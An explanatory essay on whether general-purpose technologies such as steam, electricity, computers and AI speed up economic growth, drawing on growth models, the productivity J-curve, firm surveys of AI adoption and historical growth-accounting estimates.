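# Do general-purpose technologies cause rapid economic growth? What growth models and the historical record say

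## Growth rates, productivity and general-purpose technologies

A general-purpose technology keeps improving for a long time, spreads through most of the economy and makes further inventions possible. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the usual examples. Economists have long asked whether such technologies make total output grow much faster and, if so, how many years after their invention. Interest in the question has risen with artificial intelligence (AI), because some growth models imply that AI could bring explosive growth, defined here as output growth of 20 to 30 percent a year or more.

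Growth compounds, so small differences in growth rates produce large differences in output over time. At a yearly growth rate g, output doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

| Yearly growth | Years for output to double | Output after 30 years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 35 | 1.8 |
| 5 percent | 14 | 4.3 |
| 10 percent | 7.3 | 17 |
| 30 percent | 2.6 | about 2,600 |

The first row is the baseline for comparison. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) puts long-run growth in US output per person at roughly 2 percent a year, a rate that has been stable for 150 years. This excludes growth that comes simply from having more people. At 2 percent a year, output per person multiplies nearly twentyfold over 150 years.

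When that period began, Thomas Edison was only starting to experiment with electric light. The internal combustion engine, antibiotics, the transistor, the personal computer and the internet all came later, and as far as Jones can tell none of them changed the long-run growth rate. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post on Jones's essay, raises the possibility that the economy needed this whole series of inventions just to keep growing at 2 percent. The average growth rate alone can't show whether the inventions did nothing for growth or kept it from falling, since nobody has observed a United States without electricity.

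### A higher level or a faster rate

Much confusion about technology and growth comes from mixing up two kinds of gain. A level effect is a one-time gain in output, after which growth returns to its old rate. A growth acceleration is a lasting rise in the growth rate.

Suppose a new technology makes the economy 15 percent more productive, and firms take ten years to adopt it. During those ten years it adds about 1.4 percentage points to annual growth (the tenth root of 1.15 is 1.014), so an economy that would have grown at 2 percent grows at about 3.4 percent. From the eleventh year on, growth is back at 2 percent, and the country stays 15 percent richer than it would have been without the technology.

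Three hypothetical countries each start with an output of 100. After fifty years, output is 269 in the country without the technology, 310 in the one with the level effect, and 541 in a third where the extra 1.4 points of growth never fade. The second and third countries have identical statistics for the first ten years, so a decade of fast growth is weak evidence of an acceleration unless there is an independent reason to think the source of the gains will not run out.

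*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the electric light bulb as an example of a technology that raises growth only temporarily. Nearly all work needs light, so cheap bulbs raised productivity in many workplaces by improving visibility and reducing accidents. Once every workplace had them, they stopped contributing directly to growth.

### The production function and growth accounting

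Economists usually describe the output of a whole economy with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. The standard one is

Y = A K^a L^(1−a)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, equipment), L is labour, and a is a number between zero and one. If firms pay each input what its last unit adds to output, a is also the fraction of national income that goes to the owners of capital, and 1−a is the labour share, the fraction that goes to workers. The examples below set a at 0.3, a round number not far from what rich countries have recorded.

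The remaining term, A, is total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined labour and capital. If A rises by 10%, the same capital and labour produce 10% more output. Economists cannot observe A directly. Merchants and Mechanics' *One Hundred and Fifty Years of American Growth* (2017) explains that they instead collect figures for output, capital and labour, estimate the exponent, and solve the equation for A. Measured TFP therefore reflects better technology and everything else the input figures miss, including errors in the figures themselves.

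Written in growth rates, the same formula becomes the growth-accounting equation:

growth of Y = growth of A + a × (growth of K) + (1−a) × (growth of L)

If output grows by 3 percent in a year, capital by 4 percent and labour by 1 percent, then capital accounts for 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points of output growth and labour for 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 points. That leaves 1.1 points for TFP. Output per worker grows by 2 percent, of which 1.1 points come from TFP and 0.3 × (4 − 1) = 0.9 points from capital deepening, the increase in capital per worker.

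A new technology can contribute to either part. An office's purchase of computers counts as capital deepening, while the gain when computer makers learn to build a better machine from the same inputs counts as TFP. An estimate of a technology's contribution has to add up both, and *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) does this to compare steam, electricity and information technology.

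The production function also makes clear why a single improvement fades. Let TFP rise once, by 10 percent. Output goes up by 10 percent straight away. People then save and invest out of a larger income, and capital builds up until it stands in its old proportion to output. To see where this ends, rearrange the formula so that it contains the ratio of capital to output:

Y/L = A^(1/(1−a)) × (K/Y)^(a/(1−a))

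Once K/Y is back at its old value, output per worker has risen by a factor of 1.1^(1/0.7), or about 15 percent, so the induced investment has added half as much again to the original gain. The gain stops there because each extra machine adds less output than the one before. With a at 0.3, doubling the capital stock while the workforce stays the same raises output by only 23 percent. Baily and colleagues draw the same conclusion from Robert Solow's 1956 growth model, in which productivity growth returns to trend once a technology has finished spreading. For a lasting acceleration, either A has to grow faster year after year, or something has to weaken the diminishing returns to capital.

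### Elasticity of substitution

Growth in one input can raise total output further the more easily that input can replace the others. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage by which users change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent.

Butter and margarine have a high elasticity of substitution, since many cooks will switch to margarine if butter becomes more expensive. Bicycle frames and wheels have an elasticity of practically zero. Even if frames were free, a factory could still make only one bicycle for every two wheels.

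Most cases lie somewhere between. A common formula for them, with σ for the elasticity and two equally important inputs X and Z, is

Y = (½X^r + ½Z^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

With one unit each of X and Z, output is one. If X increases a hundredfold and Z stays the same, output rises thirtyfold when the elasticity is 2 and tenfold when it is exactly 1 (the case built into the production function above). When the elasticity is one half, output does not quite double, and no further increase in X can take it past 2. When the elasticity is below one, both inputs are essential and a shortage of either limits output.

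A forecast about a technology that makes one thing extremely cheap depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one good or task can replace another, not how fast the technology improves. Jones and Tonetti apply this measure to the tasks that make up production. In their model, automation speeds up growth only slowly because tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

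### What counts as a general-purpose technology

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg started the modern literature with a paper on whether general-purpose technologies were "engines of growth", which circulated from 1992 and appeared in a journal in 1995. They defined these technologies by their wide use, their capacity for continuing technical improvement, and their tendency to prompt complementary inventions in the industries that adopt them. Bresnahan (2012) gave much the same definition in *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse*.

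Wide use makes the level effect large but still bounded, as with the light bulb. Continuing improvement keeps moving the level towards which the economy is heading. According to Baily and colleagues, complementary invention produces a series of overlapping gains, each like the one from the light bulb. Their example is the dynamo, which turns mechanical energy into electricity. Factories had used belts and shafts to carry power from a steam engine to the machines. Replacing these with wires and motors saved energy even without other changes. It also let factory owners lay out their buildings differently, a second invention that brought further gains.

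A series of level effects can look like an acceleration in growth while it lasts. If an invention that raises output by 5 percent arrives every five years, and each takes ten years to spread, two are always spreading at once and together they add about one percentage point to yearly growth. That extra growth ends after the inventions stop coming. Similarly, a new general-purpose technology that only replaces an exhausted one as a source of growth leaves the growth rate unchanged.

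Baily and colleagues identify another class of technology, the invention of a method of invention, such as the compound microscope. They expect these tools to raise productivity growth for longer because they make research more efficient. They find signs that generative AI belongs to both classes, but say its effect on growth will depend on how quickly firms adopt it.

The most detailed definition comes from Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, a review of the field published in 2018. They list six characteristics:

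1. The technology and the cluster of techniques that support it improve one another. Engineers use computers to design the chips that go into better computers.
2. It enables many later inventions that would have been impossible or too costly without it, and these enable others in turn. Electricity made the electronic computer possible, and the computer made the internet possible.
3. Some of those later inventions transform economic, social or political life.
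4. It has no close substitutes.
5. It has a wide array of applications.
6. It starts out crude, often with a narrow range of uses, and becomes more complex over time.

On the fifth point, they accept a technology with a single broad use if most of the economy depends on it. The printing press, the railway and the three-masted sailing ship therefore qualify.

### Why growth is not part of the definition

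None of the six mentions growth, and the omission is deliberate. By contrast, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General purpose technologies*, reserve the term for a new method important enough to have "a protracted aggregate impact". That definition settles the question about growth in advance, because a technology without a large effect on the economy does not qualify.

Bekar and colleagues use the laser as a test case. Astronomers, hospitals and shops all use lasers, and many inventions depend on them, so the laser counts as a general-purpose technology by the six characteristics. Yet it caused no upheaval in the wider economy. They attribute this to lasers fitting into existing ways of working, whereas most general-purpose technologies require firms to reorganise. Defining general-purpose technologies by their effects would exclude the laser from the start, so it could not be used to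 study why those effects vary.

They see the same flaw in any model that treats technology simply as the A term in the production function. In such a model, better technology must immediately raise output and TFP, so the model cannot represent a period when technology improves but measured productivity does not.

Because the definition leaves growth out, we have to check whether general-purpose technologies raise growth, and they may not. Electricity has all six characteristics to a high degree, but Ristuccia and Solomou (2014) found no general productivity boost from its use in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan in the early twentieth century. The gains varied widely across countries and industries.

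### Field's objection

Some economic historians doubt that "general-purpose technology" is a useful category. Alexander Field, whose 2011 criticisms Bekar and colleagues quote and answer, argued that it can exclude important technologies and include minor ones. The cotton gin had only one purpose but arguably a large effect on productivity, while the felt-tipped pen has many uses but hardly improved on earlier pens. Field also asked whether the histories of steam, electricity and information technology have enough in common to support a general lesson.

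The reply on the pen is convincing, because the pen has many close substitutes and so fails the fourth characteristic. On the cotton gin, Bekar and colleagues agree that inventions outside the class can have effects just as large. They also concede that the boundary is a matter of degree, and compare it to the line between an oligopoly and a competitive industry, which economists find useful although no exact number of firms marks it. These replies preserve the category. But if technologies outside it can raise productivity as much as those inside it, and some inside it have little effect on productivity, membership alone predicts very little about growth.

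It is also hard to decide which technologies count as general-purpose, and Petralia (2018) notes that researchers have reached no consensus on how to measure this. In 2004, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas used patents to test whether electricity qualifies. They found that later patents citing electrical inventions came from a narrower range of fields than those citing some other kinds of invention, including chemical ones, and concluded that electricity did not fit the usual definitions. Bekar and colleagues reply that a patent for a washing machine has no reason to cite electricity, which is surely right. They also argue that failing to find the six characteristics can never prove that a technology lacks them. That is harder to accept, because it makes a technology wrongly included on the list very difficult to remove.

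The number of technologies counted as general-purpose affects what we can learn about growth from history. Some scholars recognise only two or three since the Industrial Revolution, a tiny sample for forecasting the effect of the next one. Baily and colleagues reproduce a list of sixteen, adapted from earlier work by Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, that starts with the domestication of plants. Seven of the sixteen, from the internal combustion engine to the internet, first had an impact between the late nineteenth century and the end of the twentieth. On that count, the American growth rate of 2 percent a year already reflects a steady supply of general-purpose technologies, so another would have to be bigger or faster than its predecessors to push growth above that rate.

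## Why the gains from a general-purpose technology arrive late

A computer is of little use without software, and few firms will write software for a computer that hardly anyone owns. General-purpose technologies depend on other inventions in this way, which economists have used to explain why the gains take so long to arrive. In some of their models, growth is merely slower than it could be during the delay, while in others output must first stall or fall and then surge.

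### Makers and users wait for each other

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg divide the economy into one sector that makes the general-purpose technology, such as microprocessors, and many sectors that use it, such as the makers of computers, cars and medical scanners. The chip maker chooses z, the quality of its chips, and each user sector chooses T, the level of its own technology. Each pays for its own research. Their central assumption is that better chips make the users' research more profitable, and that better products from the users increase demand for chips, which makes chip research more profitable.

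No price for chips gives both the chip maker and its users the full return on their research. The chip maker can recover its research costs only by charging more for a chip than it costs to produce, which leaves users with less of the gain from their own inventions, so they invent less. Selling chips at the cost of production would give users the right incentive, but the chip maker would earn nothing from improving its chips. If it could charge every customer the most that customer would pay, it would have the right incentive, but users would have no incentive to invent.

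A small example shows how each shortfall makes the other worse. Suppose the chip maker's improvement z and the users' improvement T are worth z + T + zT in total, and cost z² and T² to develop. The zT term is the complementarity. The best outcome is z = T = 1, which leaves a net gain of 1. Now suppose that each side gets half of the gains, as a stand-in for the price, and pays its own development costs. With T at 1, the chip maker does best by cutting z to 0.5. Faced with a worse chip, the users cut T to 0.375, the chip maker responds by cutting z to 0.34, and both eventually settle at one third, where the net gain is 0.56. Each side's improvement is then a third of its best level, whereas without the zT term an even split would have cut it only to half.

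A second shortfall arises because one user's spending also benefits other users. A carmaker that buys more advanced chips helps pay for research that scanner makers also benefit from, but it has no reason to count their benefit when it decides how much to spend. A large, demanding customer can partly make up for this. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg give the example of the US Defense Department, which in the 1950s and 1960s was willing to pay for electronic components well beyond what the industry could then make. The Bell System and IBM played a similar role as private buyers.

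This explains why there is too little innovation. To explain why it also comes too late, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg assume that the two sides take turns innovating. In the early 1990s, for example, makers of personal computers knew roughly when Intel's next processor would arrive and how fast it would be. They could start designing around it, but they couldn't finish until they had the chip. If each side needs two years to develop a new generation and can't begin until the other has finished, chips improve once every four years. If each can do half of its work in advance, chips improve every two years. When the other side's next step is harder to foresee, each side innovates less at every turn, and both end up at a lower level of technology.

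Binding contracts between makers and users would help, but they're hard to enforce, and each user would prefer that others sign them. The result also assumes that the chip maker gains no more from a better chip than all its users combined, which Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call plausible but not certain. Nothing in the model makes output fall. It describes one group of industries, not a whole economy with a limited number of workers.

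### Output falls before it rises

In the best-known model of the whole economy, from Helpman and Trajtenberg's *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (1998), a new general-purpose technology causes a slump because the number of workers is limited. Firms make final goods from components that suit one particular technology. Workers either produce or do research, and research creates new components. When a better technology arrives, the old components don't fit it, so researchers have to start again from nothing.

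If all components cost the same, output per production worker is

λ × n^((1−α)/α)

where λ is the basic productivity of the technology and n is the number of components available for it. The number α, between zero and one, sets the elasticity of substitution between components, which is 1/(1−α). A larger variety of components makes workers more productive, and the effect is stronger when the components are poor substitutes. Firms switch when this expression becomes larger for the new technology than for the old one, so a technology with a higher λ can still lose for years because n is too small.

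In an example with α = ½, the exponent is 1. The old technology has 100 components, and the new one has a basic productivity 1.5 times as high, so firms will switch once the new one has more than 100/1.5, or about 67, components. All 100 workers start in production, and 10 then move to research, where together they complete 8 components a year. Output drops from 100 to 90 and stays there for eight years, because 64 components are still too few. After nine years the new technology has 72 components and firms have switched, but output is still only 97 because fewer people are producing. Output reaches 108 after ten years and 130 after twelve.

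In the full model, the number of researchers depends on the profits they expect, so it changes over time. Helpman and Trajtenberg had no general formula for how the cycle responds to the model's parameters, so they simulated it over a wide range of values and analysed the results statistically. Output and productivity grow slowly or decline in the first phase of the cycle, and growth picks up only in the second. Petsas (2003) explains in *The dynamic effects of general purpose technologies on Schumpeterian growth* that the stock market has its own cycle. Share values fall sharply during much of the first phase, start to recover towards its end and rise in the second. Components for the old technology become worthless once firms have switched.

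The depth and timing of the slump depend on details that the basic model simplifies. *Long-Term Growth Driven by a Sequence of General Purpose Technologies* (Schaefer, Schiess and Wehrli, 2014) describes two variations on it. Eriksson and Lindh let some of the old components work with the new technology, which makes the slump milder. Aghion and Howitt add an earlier stage in which specialists, who have no other use in the economy, design templates for the components. The technology can therefore exist for some time before any workers leave production and output falls.

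Industries also adopt a new technology at different times. Makers of hearing aids adopted the transistor first, followed by makers of radios and then of computers. Helpman and Trajtenberg (1996), in *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, found that adoption by one industry after another breaks the single cycle into a series of smaller ones. Sustained growth comes in a "second wave", when all industries have adopted the technology and return to research.

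Petsas identifies a more damaging problem with the models of Helpman and Trajtenberg and of Aghion and Howitt, in which population growth shortens the cycles until they disappear. This makes the models a poor explanation for slow growth in the United States, which is much larger now than when its factories adopted electricity. Petsas fixes the problem by assuming that research is harder in a larger market, which keeps the cycle the same length as the population grows.

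### Overlapping technologies

The early models always produce a slump and then a surge, which Bekar and colleagues trace to assumptions that the modellers made partly for convenience. In these models, a new general-purpose technology arrives from outside the economy, and only one is in use at a time. Everyone recognises it immediately and can foresee its value over its whole life, so researchers all see the same opportunity in the same year and leave production together. No other technology is spreading at that moment to make up for the loss, so total output falls and then rises over the life of that single technology.

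None of these assumptions fits the history very well. Electricity, the railway and the internal combustion engine were all in use at once, and people often fail to recognise an important technology when it first appears. Carlaw and Lipsey, in *A General Theory of Sustained Growth with CoExisting GPTs*, built a model without these assumptions. Their simulated economy uses three classes of general-purpose technology (such as power sources or materials) at the same time. Laboratories occasionally invent a new version in one class. Each research facility that develops applications adopts the new version only if it is currently more productive than the one the facility already uses. If no facility adopts it, it goes back to the laboratory for more work.

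Nobody in this economy can calculate what a technology will be worth over its lifetime, and the government pays for a fixed amount of basic research. An invention therefore sets off no rush of workers out of production. The gains also come very gradually. Carlaw and Lipsey assume that the fraction of a technology's potential available after t years is

1 / (1 + e^(7 − 0.07t))

This is about 1 percent after 35 years, 50 percent after 100 and 89 percent after 130. A new technology arrives every 35 years on average, so several technologies are always at different points on this curve.

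A facility's productivity is a geometric mean over the three classes, which further dilutes the effect of each technology. Doubling the productivity of one class multiplies the mean by the cube root of 2, a gain of 26 percent. Spread over a century, that is less than a quarter of a percentage point a year, which the simulated economy's ordinary fluctuations easily hide. Carlaw and Lipsey report trend growth of 1.9 percent a year, with large fluctuations that don't match the arrival of any one technology. They chose the model's parameters to give growth between 1.5 and 2 percent, so the 1.9 percent isn't evidence for the model. The lack of a connection between single inventions and total growth is more informative.

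They published a fuller version in 2011 as *Growth driven by structured and evolving general purpose technologies*, and Bekar and colleagues summarise many simulations with it. In these simulations, slumps and surges occur only when several technologies arrive close together, when several reach the same stage of development at about the same time, or when one is far more powerful than usual. More often, the effects cancel out. If no new technologies arrive, however, growth slows and eventually stops.

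In Harada (2009), *The division of labor in innovation between general purpose technology*, the outcome also depends on who does the research. Makers and users of the technology can do it jointly, or the makers can do it alone and sell the results. Joint research raises the level of output for a time but lowers its growth rate, while independent research by the makers raises both.

Bekar and colleagues are right that the cycle of slumps and surges comes from particular modelling assumptions, not from the six characteristics that define a general-purpose technology. They slightly overstate their conclusion that only the first generation of models made the cycle inevitable, because by their own account Petsas's later model does so as well.

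### The productivity J-curve

The slump described so far is a real fall in the production of goods. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, describes a slump that is partly a measurement error. Statisticians record an investment when a firm buys a machine, but when the firm then spends a year retraining its staff and redesigning its work around the machine, they mostly record wages with no matching output. Yet this work creates an asset that will raise the firm's output for years, which economists call intangible capital.

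This distorts TFP in both directions. Early on, statisticians miss part of what the economy produces, so measured TFP is too low. Later, they miss part of the capital that the economy uses, so they credit its contribution to TFP. In simplified form,

measured TFP growth ≈ true TFP growth − ΔN/Y + r × ΔU/Y

where N is the year's unmeasured investment, U is the stock of unmeasured capital, Y is measured output, and r is the amount that one unit of this capital adds to output each year. The symbol Δ stands for the change since the year before.

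Suppose an economy has a constant workforce, a constant stock of machines and an output of 100. For five years, its firms divert work worth 2 units of output a year from ordinary production to reorganisation. If the reorganisation succeeds, each unit diverted adds 0.15 to output in every later year. The last column of the table shows the case where the reorganisation proves worthless.

| Year | Unmeasured investment | Measured output, success | Measured output, failure |
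|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 98.0 | 98 |
| 2 | 2 | 98.3 | 98 |
| 5 | 2 | 99.2 | 98 |
| 6 | 0 | 101.5 | 100 |
| 7 | 0 | 101.5 | 100 |

Measured labour and capital never change, so measured TFP moves exactly with measured output. In the successful case, it falls by 2 percent, rises slowly, jumps by 2.3 percent in year 6 and then stops growing. Plotted over time, this looks roughly like a J. True TFP is flat throughout, because the whole gain is an ordinary return on the investment. Most of the jump in year 6 comes from people going back to their usual work, so even the failed reorganisation produces a jump of 2 percent that year.

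Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson used stock prices to estimate the size of the distortion. If investors value a firm at far more than its recorded assets, and the difference rises with the firm's spending on computers and software, the excess may be the value of the intangible capital that goes with them. Their correction puts US TFP 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017, which adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth between those dates. That is a useful addition, but much too small to count as a boom. The correction may also be too large, since share prices also reflect monopoly profits and investors' optimism.

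### Whether firms that adopt AI show the dip

If the J-curve is right, productivity should fall at firms that have recently adopted AI and have had to reorganise for it. The most direct test is *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025) by McElheran, Yang, Kroff and Brynjolfsson, who used US Census Bureau surveys of manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. In a simple comparison, adoption was associated with a 1.33 percentage point fall in productivity. Firms that expect to benefit from AI are more likely to adopt it, so this comparison understates the short-run loss. Correcting for this raised the estimate to as much as 60 percentage points.

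A range from about 1 to 60 is too wide to tell us much about the size of the dip, and a loss near the top of it would be hard to miss in any factory. There is better evidence that the dip occurred, because other changes at the adopting firms are consistent with it. They held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. The losses were concentrated in older businesses, where about a third of the loss was associated with abandoning structured management practices, such as tracking production targets. Firms that had adopted AI before 2017 grew faster later, which would be the rising part of the J. But this finding covers only firms that survived, and firms for which AI went badly are less likely to have done so.

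These surveys came before chatbots and coding agents, and newer data on firms look different. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues studied more than 12,000 European firms. To separate the effect of AI from other differences between firms that adopt it and firms that don't, they matched each European firm with similar American ones and used the American firms' adoption as a proxy for the European firm's exposure to AI. Adoption raised output per worker by about 4 percent, with no sign of an early loss. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80 percent reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next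 three.

The results may be compatible, because putting machine vision on an assembly line means rearranging the line, while an office worker can start using a chatbot in an afternoon. In that respect the chatbot is more like the laser, which fitted into existing ways of working. It would then cause little or no dip in productivity, but the J-curve would also give no reason to expect a later surge unless firms reorganise around it. The survey of executives is weaker evidence in any case, because few managers can tell whether a tool has changed their firm's productivity by 1 percent.

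### Inferring a surge from a delay

A few years without visible gains don't show whether a new technology will succeed. Electricity and computers took decades to produce large gains, but a technology that is going to disappoint would also show none in its early years.

Suppose someone initially thinks a technology is equally likely to succeed late or to disappoint. Suppose also that the probability of five years without visible gains is 80 percent if it will succeed late and 95 percent if it will disappoint. After five such years, the probability of success falls from 50 percent to 0.80/(0.80 + 0.95), or about 46 percent. The missing gains would make a surge more likely only if successful technologies went without early gains more often than disappointing ones.

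That could happen because firms reorganise most for the technologies they have the highest hopes for, so a deep dip might be a good sign. But the dip reflects what firms expect, and they can be wrong. In the table above, the successful and failed reorganisations have identical figures in the first year and differ by only 0.3 in the second.

The historical comparison is biased because it includes only technologies that succeeded, such as electricity and computers. Bekar and colleagues mention hydrogen fuel cells, which had many of the characteristics of a general-purpose technology, but engineers could not make them efficient enough for wide use. Someone waiting for fuel cells to speed up growth could also have cited electricity's slow start as a reason to expect the gains later.

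The models also don't show how long the delay will last. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, conclude that economists can say a good deal about which firms will adopt a known technology and for what purpose, but little about when the next one and its gains will come. Better evidence would come from following the same firms for years, including those that close or abandon the technology. If a surge in growth is coming, firms that adopted early and reorganised should outperform similar firms that did not, well before the surge appears in national figures.

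## How much steam, electricity and computers added to growth

Economists have estimated how much steam, electricity and computers each added to national growth. The largest estimate, for American computing in the late 1990s, is just under 2 percentage points a year. Steam added almost nothing to British growth until about sixty years after James Watt patented an improved engine in 1769.

### Isolating one technology

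To isolate one technology, economists separate out the parts of capital deepening and TFP growth that belong to it. Crafts and Woltjer (2021), in *Growth accounting in economic history*, give the formula for computers, and Crafts adds a term for spillovers:

contribution = s × (growth of the technology's capital per worker) + m × (TFP growth in the industries that make it) + spillovers

Here s is the fraction of national income that goes to the owners of that capital, and m is the output of the industries that make the equipment, divided by GDP. Spillovers are TFP gains in the industries that use the equipment, beyond what its owners earn on it. If one factory works out a better layout for electric machines and others copy it for free, the copiers' gain is a spillover.

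Crafts's figures for American computing in 1974–90 show how the first two terms work. The stock of computer hardware grew by 28.8 percent a year, and its owners received about 1 percent of national income. Hardware therefore contributed 28.8 × 0.01 = 0.29 percentage points to annual output growth. Software and communication equipment added about 0.12 points each. TFP growth in making computers and chips added 0.17, for a total of about 0.7.

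The stock of computer hardware grew 28.8 percent a year, fast enough to double in under three years, but it raised economic growth by less than a third of a percentage point. A new technology's capital is too small a part of the economy to add much to growth, and by the time its share is large, its fastest expansion is often over.

### Social savings

Economic historians have an older measure, which Robert Fogel made famous in a 1964 study of American railways. The social saving is the extra cost of doing the same job without the technology:

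social saving = (price by canal − price by rail) × quantity carried by rail

If customers spend 2 percent of national income on rail freight, and canals would have charged twice as much, the social saving is 2 percent of national income. This overstates the loss from not having railways, because customers would have shipped less at canal prices.

In *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2002) reports two estimates of steam's contribution to the British economy. G. N. von Tunzelmann calculated that national income in 1800 would have been about 0.1 percent lower without Watt's engine. G. R. Hawke put the social saving from railways in England and Wales in 1850 at £9.7 million, a little under 2 percent of British output.

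Growth accounting measures everything that investment in railways yielded, while the social saving measures only how much more it yielded than the alternative, because it assumes that investors could have earned the same return on other projects. In growth-accounting terms, the social saving includes the TFP but leaves out the capital deepening. Crafts expects many economists to favour an answer in between, because investors could hardly have put so much money into other projects without driving down the return.

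### Steam in Britain

Crafts estimates that steam added less than 0.01 percentage points a year to growth in British output per worker between 1760 and 1830. Britain had few engines, with a combined capacity of about 35,000 horsepower in 1800 and 160,000 in 1830. They burned a lot of coal, and in most of the textile industry water power remained cheaper until the 1830s. The capital cost of engines did not fall between 1800 and about 1840, whereas computer prices later fell steadily.

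Between 1830 and 1860, steam's contribution to growth rose to 0.24 percentage points a year. Railways accounted for 0.20 of this, and stationary engines in factories and mines for only 0.04. Three quarters of the total came from capital deepening, which a social-savings-style calculation would leave out, putting steam's contribution at just 0.06 points.

Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, finds that steam had its greatest effect on growth about a hundred years after Watt's invention, once high-pressure engines had come into use. These engines used less coal, and the price of steam power to its users had roughly halved by the mid-1850s. Crafts and Woltjer estimate that steam added an average of 0.30 percentage points a year to growth in 1830–70 and 0.31 in 1870–1910, with the peak in the third quarter of the nineteenth century.

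Steam added little to growth at first, which helps explain why British growth rose so slowly during the Industrial Revolution. TFP grew by only about 0.3 percent a year in 1760–1800 and 0.4 percent in 1800–30. Much of the economy, such as domestic service, used no new technology, and other inventions contributed more than steam to the productivity growth that did occur. Output per worker grew by 0.78 percent a year between 1780 and 1860, and a small group of modernised industries (cotton, wool, iron, canals, ships and railways) contributed 0.46 percentage points of that. Von Tunzelmann noted that inventors had developed all the famous textile machines of the period for other sources of power.

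### Electricity in American factories

David (1989) remarked that people in 1900 might well have said that dynamos were everywhere except in the economic statistics. TFP in American manufacturing grew by 0.5 percent a year between 1899 and 1919, then by 5.3 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Factories' output from the same inputs therefore rose 10 percent over the first twenty years and 68 percent over the next ten.

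David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, trace much of the surge to a change in how factories used electric motors. At first, many owners kept their shafts and belts and used each motor to drive a group of machines. This "group drive" suited existing buildings, which were still too useful to scrap. In the 1920s, firms invested heavily in new plants, which let them switch to "unit drive", in which every machine has its own motor.

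The main benefits of unit drive came from changes in factory layout. Without overhead shafts to support, buildings could be lighter and have a single storey. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, so that materials no longer travelled back and forth across the plant. They could also alter one department without stopping the others. As a result, the capital needed for each unit of output fell in all but two of seventeen industry groups during the decade. Electricity had also become cheaper, as utilities built large central power stations and regional networks. Its share of the power used in manufacturing rose from just over 50 percent in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929.

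*Early twentieth century productivity growth dynamics*, a companion paper by David and Wright (1999), compares industries to estimate how much of the surge came from separate motors. TFP growth accelerated more in industries that had adopted unit drive more widely. According to Crafts, the strength of this relationship implies that the motors contributed 2.4 of the 5.3 points of annual TFP growth in manufacturing. Manufacturing made up about 30 percent of the economy, so the motors added roughly 0.7 points a year (0.3 × 2.4) to TFP growth in the country as a whole. Including the power companies and the makers of electrical machinery brings electricity's total contribution in the 1920s to 0.98 points a year, nearly half of the growth in output per person.

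Comparing industries can overstate the gain from electricity if well-managed industries bought more motors and also improved in other ways, because some of the gain attributed to motors would come from good management. If electricity helped every industry equally, the comparison would miss the gain entirely.

David and Wright don't think technology was the only cause. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and Congress restricted it in the 1920s. After 1920, industrial wages relative to other prices were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. Electrification made careful hiring and a stable workforce more worthwhile, because one unreliable worker could hold up a fast, tightly connected production line.

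By the late 1930s, British factories used electric power about as widely as American ones, but their productivity growth had risen by much less. TFP growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6 percent a year in 1873–1913 to 1.9 percent in 1924–37, an increase of 1.3 percentage points, compared with 4.8 in the United States. As in the United States, factories came to need less capital per unit of output. The comparison is imperfect because Britain had lost export markets and had an overvalued currency in the 1920s, but it suggests that electric motors alone would not have produced the American surge.

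Later research has cut the estimate for electricity by more than half. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, repeated the comparison with more manufacturing industries and a better correction for the rising education of the workforce. They found that spillovers from electric motors added only 0.16 points a year to national TFP growth in the 1920s, not 0.7. Electricity's TFP contribution, including power companies and machinery makers, was 0.23 points, about 14 percent of national TFP growth. Using the same test, they found no clear spillovers in the 1930s. Crafts and Woltjer's later survey puts the TFP contribution in the 1920s slightly higher, at 0.30 points.

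### Computers and the Solow paradox

In 1987, Robert Solow wrote that people could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, an observation that became known as the Solow paradox. American firms were buying computers in large numbers, yet TFP growth fell from 2.2 percent a year in 1960–73 to 0.5 percent in 1973–89.

Crafts argues that the real puzzle is why economists expected so much from computers so soon. Computing already added about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth in the 1970s and 1980s, more than twice what steam added on average in its best decades. Productivity growth slowed because growth in the rest of the economy fell by more than computers could offset. In the late 1990s, computing's contribution rose to 1.86 points a year.

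The boom lasted less than a decade. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, found that the contribution fell to 0.64 points a year in 2004–12, slightly below its level before 1995. Part of the fall came from manufacturers moving abroad. After 2000, the output of American makers of computers, communication equipment and chips fell by more than 70 percent as a share of business output. But the contribution from using the equipment, which does not depend on where firms make it, also fell by about half.

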